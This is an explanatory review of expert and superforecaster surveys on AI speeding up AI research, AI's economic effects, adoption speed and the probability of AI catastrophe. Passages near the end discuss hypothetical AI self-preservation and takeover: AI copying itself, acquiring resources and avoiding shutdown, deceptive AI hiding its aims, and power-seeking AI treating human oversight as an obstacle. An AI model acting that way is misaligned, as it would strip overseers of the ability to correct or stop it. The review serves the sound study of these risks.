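The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel took up the subject in Wave 4, between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The organisers designed the round to draw out forecasts about AI-driven research leading to an explosion of capabilities, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But none of the main questions asked how much AI would speed up AI research. They asked about things the loop might affect:

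| Question | Starting point | Median expert forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | None given | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 |
| Value of top AI companies per employee | $14.2 million (2025) | $20 million by the end of 2030, $32 million by the end of 2040 |
| Share of new hires at 15 large technology companies with up to a year's experience | 7% | 7.8% at the end of 2040 |
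| Capacity of the world's largest data centres | 36 gigawatts (2024) | 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030 |

The programming question is the most relevant to the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. The set contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Forecasts also varied widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

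The forecasts for company value per employee look incompatible with a strong loop in the next few years. They imply growth of 6–7% a year until 2030 and less than 5% a year afterwards. If a few thousand employees were directing millions of AI researchers, investors would presumably value each employee far more highly. However, share prices are a noisy measure of research speed. The median expert gave a one-in-four chance that value per employee would reach $21 million in 2026, which is above the forecast for 2030. In their written reasons, some panelists attributed high valuations to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenue without more staff.

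Experts also forecast when three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each report a value of at least $10 billion. The median expert gave this a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. The typical expert therefore expected AI to replace a lot of skilled labor, but not within two years.

The panel could give these answers without rejecting the loop. Its median forecasts fit either a weak loop or one that becomes strong only in the 2030s. Its spring 2026 forecasts also put a long gap between day-long software tasks and AGI, which could mean that AI speeds up AI research considerably but the gains are slow to reach other fields. Few of the AI researchers interviewed in 2025 rejected the loop outright.

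Wave 4 also predates nearly all the evidence from Anthropic, so its answers may no longer reflect what the panelists think. The Forecasting Research Institute could find out by asking them how many times faster AI research will be in 2028 than it would be without AI, and what share of it AI will do by itself. Sarma and colleagues consider the acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. They suggest that people who expect a long wait should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. The share at Anthropic rose from 1% to 26% in five months, by its own measure.

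## How much would capable AI change the economy?

AI could transform AI research and still take years to change the rest of the economy. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts two economists' estimates. Daron Acemoglu projects that AI will raise American productivity by a total of 0.71% over ten years. Anton Korinek's scenarios include output growth of up to 18% a year, a rate that would make the economy about five times as large over the same period.

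Such a gap could arise because economists have different AI systems in mind. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects published estimates and concludes that people disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and much less about the economics. If so, people who agree about AI's abilities should give similar growth forecasts.

### Forecasts with and without rapid progress

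The economic survey by Karger and colleagues can test this idea, because the same people forecast both AI's progress and its effects. The researchers work at the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, including Yale, Stanford and Pennsylvania. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists and 52 AI industry and policy professionals who met the survey's criteria, along with superforecasters and members of the public.

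The survey has three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the moderate one, AI can do nearly all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person five days. In the rapid one, it also finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation or practical difficulties could delay its use.

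People forecast the American economy as they really expected it to develop, and again on the assumption that each scenario had come true. These are the economists' medians:

| Measure | Recent level | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI progress | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in output, averaged over five years | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
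| Yearly growth in productivity (output from the same labor and capital) | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Share of adults who work or are looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Share of income that goes to workers | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

The economists forecast that if machines surpassed people at most mental and physical work by 2030, the economy would be about 25% larger in 2050 than it would otherwise be. That is a big gain, but growth would still be slower than in the post-war boom of 1951–73, when it averaged 4.1%.

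The economists expected a larger change in employment. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the expected fall in labor force participation, or about 10 million lost jobs, to AI, and the rest mostly to trends such as an aging population. The median economist expected unemployment of only 6% in 2050 even with rapid AI progress, but people who have given up looking for work don't count as unemployed.

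Economists most often wrote that such capable AI would add so little growth because firms would adopt it slowly and unevenly. They also mentioned trade wars, falling immigration and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may also have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. The economists' pooled forecasts imply a 10% chance that growth will exceed 8.4% in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. Under the same condition, they imply about a 14% chance that fewer than 45% of adults will be in the labor force, meaning tens of millions of people would have left it.

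### Do economists disagree about AI or about its effects?

Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts and calculated how much of the spread came from each source. They used a standard rule of statistics:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

Growth to 2030 would be hard to predict even if everyone knew how capable AI would be, because 95% of the variance is within scenarios. The standard deviation is 1.49 percentage points, so the total variance, which is the standard deviation squared, is about 2.2. The average economist gave rapid progress a 14% chance, and expected growth was roughly one point higher with it than without it. The variance between scenarios is therefore about 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or 0.12, which is 5% of the total.

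Each part has two sources, because economists are unsure themselves and also disagree with each other:

| Source of variance | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2050 | Labor force participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the effects of a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about those effects | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
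| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The two kinds of disagreement together account for 16.4% of the variance in growth to 2030, and roughly 98% of that disagreement is about effects. Karger and colleagues conclude that Cunningham is wrong, at least about economists.

The 98% result is less decisive than it seems. Disagreement about the chance of rapid AI progress contributes little to this calculation partly because the economists agree that even very capable AI would have modest effects. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 10% chance and another gives it 30%. If both think it would add one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.2 points. If both think it would add 20 points, their forecasts differ by four points.

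The scenarios also describe AI only as of 2030. Two economists who both assume rapid progress until then may expect very different AI in 2050, and the calculation counts this as disagreement about AI's economic effects. They may also imagine different abilities in 2030 when given the same scenario. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this last problem but think it is small, because people's written explanations showed a similar understanding of the scenarios.

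The forecasts are better evidence that people disagree about AI's effects. Even in the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, no group's median growth forecast for 2050 was above 5.3%. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who suggested that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of this decade. He may expect more capable AI than the rapid scenario describes, but that alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

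### How a few tasks can hold back the rest

One reason to expect modest growth is that most products need many kinds of work. A hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs nurses and operating theatres. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. When it is below 1, the scarce kinds of work limit total output, however abundant the others become.

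With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula for output is simple:

output = 1 / (a/A + b/B)

Here a is the share of tasks that AI does, b is the share that people do, and A and B are how productive each set of tasks is. If A and B are both 1 at the start, output is also 1. If AI then makes half of all tasks infinitely productive, a/A shrinks to zero and output becomes 1/0.5, so it only doubles. If AI does the same for 95% of tasks, output becomes 1/0.05, a twentyfold increase, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

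This assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over do nothing else. If they all move to the remaining tasks, the gains are much larger:

| Share of tasks AI makes limitlessly productive | Output if displaced workers stop working | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times |

The table gives the size of the economy, not how fast it grows. An economy that doubles its output over four years grows by 19% a year, compared with only 1.7% if the doubling takes 40 years. Two economists who agree about bottlenecks can therefore give growth forecasts that differ tenfold because one expects automation to happen much faster.

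#### An explosive-growth model

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the world economy. The model's three linked parts convert investment into effective compute, effective compute into automated tasks, and automated tasks into output, some of which pays for more AI.

The model's elasticity is about 0.6, so bottlenecks are nearly as strong as in the example above. Growth is still very fast, because companies can add AI workers by building more chips, much faster than the human population can grow. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, which the paper calls explosive, requires AI to automate 50–70% of tasks.

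Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles: investors were unsure how much AI could automate, AI companies could capture only part of the value they created, and displaced workers couldn't change tasks. With all three, growth was still 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks. They conclude that bottlenecks between tasks are a weaker argument against rapid growth than they had thought.

The dates and amounts in the model are much less believable. With its standard settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The optimal investment in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion, 50 times OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project. The figure is this high partly because the model has a single planner who knows what AI will be able to do and invests for everyone's benefit. Accounting for investors' uncertainty lowers the figure but leaves it far above real spending,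 so the model probably omits something that matters to real investors.

Some critics point out that the model doesn't explicitly include the time firms take to adopt new technology, or the robots that physical work would need. Others find it too cautious, because it leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI and doesn't allow AI software to improve explosively by itself. Potlogea and Ho therefore present the model as a reason to take explosive growth seriously, without being confident that it will happen.

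#### Why some economists' figures are so small

Acemoglu used a much simpler method, a formula that essentially multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the average cost saving on that work. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that he and the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel both used this formula in 2024 and got very different answers. If AI affects 5% of work and cuts its cost by 15%, productivity rises by about 0.75% in total. If both figures are 30%, productivity rises by 9%.

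Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Aghion and Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points. Both estimates start from the tasks that AI at about GPT-4's level could do, so they hardly conflict with Epoch AI's model, in which AI eventually does every task. Cunningham's explanation fits growth forecasts well, since much of the gap between the lowest and highest comes from assumptions about AI.

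Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use one model to produce both small and very large effects. The work comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company, and covers the American economy up to 2030. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, reports the resulting size of the economy in January 2030:

| Scenario | American output | Compared with no AI |
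|---|---|---|
| No AI | $33.56 trillion | – |
| Modest | $34.10 trillion | 1.6% more |
| Substantial | $36.34 trillion | 8% more |
| Extreme | $44.44 trillion | 32% more |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Economic growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. When Korinek and colleagues surveyed American adults about AI, the median answers matched the substantial scenario.

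These scenarios combine what AI can do with how much people use it. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an interactive version of the model, lets readers enter their own expectations of both. Much of the difference between the extreme scenario and the economists' forecasts comes from how much they expect AI to be used. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of all cognitive work, while the median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues thought that, even with rapid progress, generative AI would *assist* with only 24% of working hours in 2030.

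#### Expecting both very capable AI and modest growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas are a clear counterexample to Cunningham's explanation. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they write that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening and will continue, and they accept that a standard textbook model can produce explosive growth. Yet they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They have bet publicly that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

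They argue that growth above 10% would require all of the following:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending a large share of their money on the things AI produces.
- Someone can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, and technology then advances explosively.

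AI's effect on growth depends partly on how people spend the money it saves them. If AI made legal advice almost free, most people would buy somewhat more of it and spend the savings on housing, restaurants or childcare. Those sectors would then make up a larger share of the economy, and further progress in legal AI would add less and less to growth.

Some of the five conditions may not be necessary. Epoch AI's model produces growth above 20% without any technological progress outside AI. But that result depends on fast automation and heavy investment, and Moll and Imas have good reasons to doubt both.

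They also point out that growth of 4–5% a year would be a huge change, because it would double the economy in about 15 years. Growth of 16.6% would make it ten times as large in the same period. Forecasters who expect double-digit growth should say what people would buy with ten times as much income.

Automating all mental work wouldn't remove every bottleneck either. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that growth would speed up once human thought is no longer essential, but that physical capital, such as factories and machines, would then limit it.

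### How fast will people adopt AI?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument for slow adoption in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a technology takes decades to spread through society because people, organisations and laws change slowly. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean AI will be unimportant.

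Safety is one reason for delay in adopting AI. "AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then the prediction was of little use. Errors like this are hard to find in a complex system, so hospitals have good reason to test each tool slowly in real use.

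The argument is about adoption, so it is neither supported by a disappointing AI model nor refuted by an impressive one. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that readers persuaded by the disappointment over GPT-5 may have misunderstood them.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the argument in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. They sort opinions about AI by whether people take its potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its use seriously, and they think too few people do both.

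Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Many technologists predict that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases. Sceptics reply that AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the obstacle, but ask whether better regulation or computer simulations could speed them up. Good policy could therefore shorten the delays they expect.

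This position is closer to the scenario writers' than the 2025 essay might suggest, though the two sides still disagree somewhat about AI's abilities. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

#### AI could speed up its own adoption

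Unlike earlier technologies, capable AI could help companies adopt it. A factory that switched to electric motors needed engineers to redesign the building and managers to reorganise the work. An AI that can do most office work could rewrite a company's old software, train its staff and prepare the safety documents that a regulator requires. If it could use the same email and software as a human employee, a company might barely need to reorganise. New companies built around AI could also take customers from competitors that are slower to adopt it.

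This argument is strong when adoption is slow because it takes a lot of skilled work. It is weaker when adoption depends on waiting for something to happen or getting people to agree. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however quickly AI can analyse the results. A legislature may refuse to allow AI doctors even if they are better than human ones. Moll and Imas also dispute the comparison with new employees, arguing that adding AI isn't like adding a million workers to the economy.

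AI will therefore probably change some industries much faster than others, reaching software and advertising long before hospitals and courts. The slow industries could then limit growth in the whole economy, as in the formula above. A superintelligence might find ways around even these obstacles, but that is a further claim about AI's power, which evidence from today's office software can't establish.

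#### What the adoption figures show

AI has spread quickly but not deeply. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures that a quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of those in computing and publishing. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

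In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence, mostly in June, for the Federal Reserve Board. They found that adoption was growing fast but most firms used AI very little or not at all. So far, the effects on jobs and productivity appear small. Productivity growth has picked up recently, but they attribute this to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. The clearest effects come from building AI, which has led to a surge of investment in data centres and raised memory chip prices.

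These figures fit slow adoption, but they don't refute the fast scenarios. *AI 2027*, one of those scenarios, also has only a small rise in unemployment by the time AI surpasses people at AI research. Productivity statistics can also lag. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes research on a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend heavily on reorganisation that the statistics don't measure, and the gains appear later.

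A better test would measure how long an ability takes to go from the first AI system that has it to everyday use in most firms. If that delay is shrinking with each new ability, AI may already be speeding up its own adoption. If it stays at many years while AI keeps improving, Kapoor and colleagues are probably right about what sets the pace.

Modest growth forecasts can also come from people who expect AI to have enormous effects. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence. He mainly expects growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone.

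## How likely is an AI catastrophe, and why do estimates differ so much?

Economic forecasts can't measure the danger Yudkowsky has in mind, because growth could look ordinary until the disaster. Several groups have therefore estimated the probability of catastrophe directly, and their estimates differ far more than their predicted dates for AGI. In one study, two groups spent two months on the same question and ended with median estimates of 0.12% and 20%.

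### What each group forecast

These estimates mean little without the exact event and deadline. In the table, "catastrophe" means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports the medians from the 2022 tournament. The other figures come from Grace and colleagues and from Wave 9 of the LEAP panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

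| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Median chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Catastrophe | 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
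| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people can't control advanced AI | None | 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, assuming slow AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe | 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, assuming rapid AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe | 2100 | 10% |

Estimates in the tournament depended almost as much on which event was being forecast as on who was forecasting it. Experts and superforecasters each thought catastrophe was about four to six times as likely as extinction. For the same event, the experts' median was about six to eight times the superforecasters'.

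The experts' 3% is also imprecise. Grace and colleagues give it a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10%, compared with 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters' estimate. Experts on nuclear and biological threats put the chance of extinction from AI at 2%, and general specialists in existential risk put it at 4.75%.

Wording may have affected the AI researchers' estimates of small probabilities. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could destroy or disempower humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the median estimate was 10% for loss of control and 5% for any AI cause. Different people answered the two questions, and the medians exaggerate the difference because many people choose round numbers. The share who gave at least 10% was 51% for loss of control and 47% for any AI cause, a gap that could be due to chance. Support theory would also predict this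 gap, because naming a specific cause brings more evidence to mind.

A third version of the question set a limit of 100 years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes the mean answer, 14.4%, but the median was 5%. As with the AGI forecasts, a minority of respondents with very high estimates pulls up the mean.

When forecasts for advanced AI move earlier, estimates of catastrophic risk don't always rise. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, but their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the median stayed at 5%.

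LEAP's experts think faster AI progress makes a catastrophe more likely. They put the chance of one by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. By 2050, the figures are 1% and 5%. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. The median expert attributed roughly 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is slow, and about two-thirds if it is rapid.

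Even assuming rapid progress, LEAP's experts gave a slightly lower figure for 2100 than the tournament's AI experts gave without that assumption. This is probably partly because the tournament set out to recruit specialists in threats to humanity.

#### Smaller disasters

Forecasters who think extinction very unlikely may still expect AI to cause serious harm. LEAP participants also estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster put it at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

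Other serious harms don't appear in the death toll. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. The experts also expect Americans to report $70 billion of losses from cybercrime in 2031 if progress is rapid, and $46 billion if it is slow.

Some LEAP forecasters expect a smaller disaster to prompt new protections before AI can cause a much larger one. They can therefore give a high probability to the smaller disaster and a very low probability to the larger one.

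### Personal estimates and *AI 2027*

Well-known individuals' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, popularly called "P(doom)", range from near 0% to almost 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 20% for Yoshua Bengio, 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton and 10–25% for Dario Amodei. The AI researcher Yann LeCun considers the risk effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Ranking or averaging these figures would be misleading, because many of these people give no deadline, and some mean extinction while others mean a permanent loss of human control.

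Some warnings are conditional. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September. He wrote that if superintelligence arrives before alignment methods become more reliable, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. A reader could agree with him and still think the overall risk is small because they expect alignment research to succeed or superintelligence to take centuries.

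The AI Futures Project describes *AI 2027* as only "one of many possible futures" and gives no probability for either ending. In the "race" ending, AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, which would easily meet LEAP's definition of a catastrophe by 2030. The median LEAP expert gave such a catastrophe a 1% chance, even assuming rapid progress. The committee's 6–4 vote to keep using the dangerous AI is an event in the story, so it doesn't imply a 60% chance of disaster.

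### How small differences multiply

The usual argument for an AI catastrophe has three main steps. Very capable AI arrives, its aims conflict with ours, and it prevails over people's attempts to stop it. To estimate the risk, a forecaster gives each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened, then multiplies the three. The table does this for two invented people:

| Step | Worried person | Doubtful person | Ratio |
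|---|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI arrives by 2100 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Its aims conflict with ours | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| It prevails | 50% | 2% | 25 |
| All three | 22.5% | 0.12% | 188 |

The doubtful person expects very capable AI and takes conflicting aims seriously, but ends up with a risk almost 200 times lower. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result with four inputs. One of its illustrative scenarios combines a probability of 20% with three of 10% to get 0.38%, the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction. The inputs were chosen to match that forecast, so the example can't show how superforecasters reasoned.

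Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also mislead if the forecaster treats the steps as independent. An AI good enough at deception to hide its aims would probably also be good at overcoming resistance, so the third step is more likely than it would be for an ordinary AI.

The danger could also recur. Suppose, as another invented example, that each year after very capable AI arrives carries an independent 1% risk of catastrophe. Humanity would have to avoid catastrophe every year to survive, and the chance of at least one catastrophe within 50 years would be 39%.

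### Two months of debate between 22 forecasters

Karger and colleagues found that debate in the 2022 tournament had changed few minds. So in April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran a smaller project on AI alone, an "adversarial collaboration" in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

The organisers chose 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, from the tournament participants who had put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% and explained their reasoning well. For the "concerned" group, they looked for 11 people likely to give an existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them, and the rest were other AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. Because the organisers selected people for their disagreement, the gap between the groups doesn't show how common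 either view is.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year. A disaster could kill billions of people without meeting this definition.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read background material, and most also questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's views.

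| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of existential catastrophe, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median chance, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range of answers, at the end | 0.0001–2% | 2.4–55% |
| Median chance that AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Even the small convergence therefore had little to do with the sceptics' arguments.

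The demanding definition of existential catastrophe explains part of the gap, as the bottom row of the table shows. The concerned group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptics' for an existential catastrophe, but 32 times for the deaths of 60% of humanity. Many sceptics thought that killing the last people, in remote places, would be especially hard.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. However, one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics never mentioned the first argument on the concerned group's list, that avoiding extinction would require many things to go right.

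#### What would change their minds?

The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's forecasts. They looked for ones whose answers would be known by 2030. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on a few. They estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

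The table gives group medians for some of these events. For comparison, the starting estimates of the risk were 0.10% for sceptics and 25% for the concerned group.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
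| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least a 5% chance | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |
| Specialists agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.10% | 5% | 2% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 0.20% | 11.5% | 40% |
| American economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 0.10% | 25% | 25% |

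Each side would respond most to its own authorities. The sceptics' estimate of the risk would rise tenfold if superforecasters changed their minds, but wouldn't change if alignment researchers did. The concerned group's estimate would fall by three-quarters if alignment researchers changed their minds.

The question about METR, then called ARC Evals, would do the most to bring the two sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues measured this for every possible pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant. In the pair with the middle result, the forecasts were:

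| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Risk of existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If METR finds the abilities, these two people will disagree more. If it doesn't, they will disagree less, because the concerned participant will be somewhat reassured. Their combined estimate of the chance that METR finds them is 22%, so on average the gap should shrink by about one percentage point, or roughly 5%.

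Such a small effect doesn't prove that people are stubborn. A consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. So whatever the question, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance that she will later put it at 1%, and she must expect to stay sceptical.

Some answers would widen the disagreement between the groups. Both groups think the alignment researchers probably won't halve their estimates. If the researchers don't, the concerned group will become more worried and most sceptics won't change their views. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the gap between the middle pair on that question to grow by about 10%.

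Evidence about the economy wouldn't resolve the disagreement either. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. But when the 22 participants assumed such growth would happen, ten raised their estimate of the risk, eight lowered it and four didn't change it. Some took explosive growth as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was close.

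#### The next thousand years

The two groups hardly disagreed about the first step in the argument. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass people in over 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If an existential catastrophe requires such AI, dividing the final forecasts by these figures gives the risk once it exists. The result is about 0.13% for sceptics and 23% for the concerned group, so nearly all the disagreement must lie in the later steps. (The division is approximate, because it uses group medians.)

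The two groups did disagree about how soon such AI would become powerful. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future, the concerned group gave a median year of 2045 and the sceptics 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never". Sceptics expected some important tasks to need people for a long time, and AI's physical abilities to develop more slowly than its mental ones. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

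Over longer periods, the groups' forecasts for a wider set of bad outcomes came much closer. The set included extinction, the loss of half the population and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10:

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

(The rows don't add up because they are medians.) The sceptics therefore expected much of the danger to come after 2100, when an existential catastrophe would no longer count in the main question.

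The two groups may agree on the total danger over the next thousand years while expecting different disasters. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. The sceptics gave the higher chance, 4% against 2%, of a large fall in well-being caused by people misusing AI.

### Base rates or the behaviour of goal-directed systems?

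The sceptics reasoned mainly from base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened. Technology has usually changed the world slowly, people have kept other dangerous inventions under some control, and no machine has ever brought humanity close to extinction. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that sceptics tend to think the world is resilient, and that the two sides disagree about how well people can coordinate and regulate AI.

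Recent events give this view some support. LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave even odds that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order didn't count as restricting an initial release because the models were already out, but it shows that a government can act quickly against a leading AI company.

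The best objection is that the base rate depends on what AI is compared to. The concerned group compared advanced AI to the arrival of humans, which wiped out large mammals on most continents. By that comparison, the outlook is bad as soon as AI becomes much more capable than people. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) also separates risks that recur every year from the risk of a single event, such as an invention. A long history without disaster is good evidence that a yearly risk is low, but weak evidence about something nobody has built before.

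The expectation that society will respond also has a weakness. It holds only if people notice a warning in time, which a deceptive AI might not give, and if competing companies are then willing to slow down.

The concerned group reasoned instead from how a goal-directed system would behave. An AI could achieve more of almost any goal with extra resources, and would fail if someone switched it off. Many different goals could therefore lead an AI to seek power and resist control, a tendency called instrumental convergence. An AI could endanger people this way without hating them. *Extinction of the human species* describes how a very capable system might treat human oversight as an obstacle, then change the Earth's environment on a large scale regardless of whether people survived.

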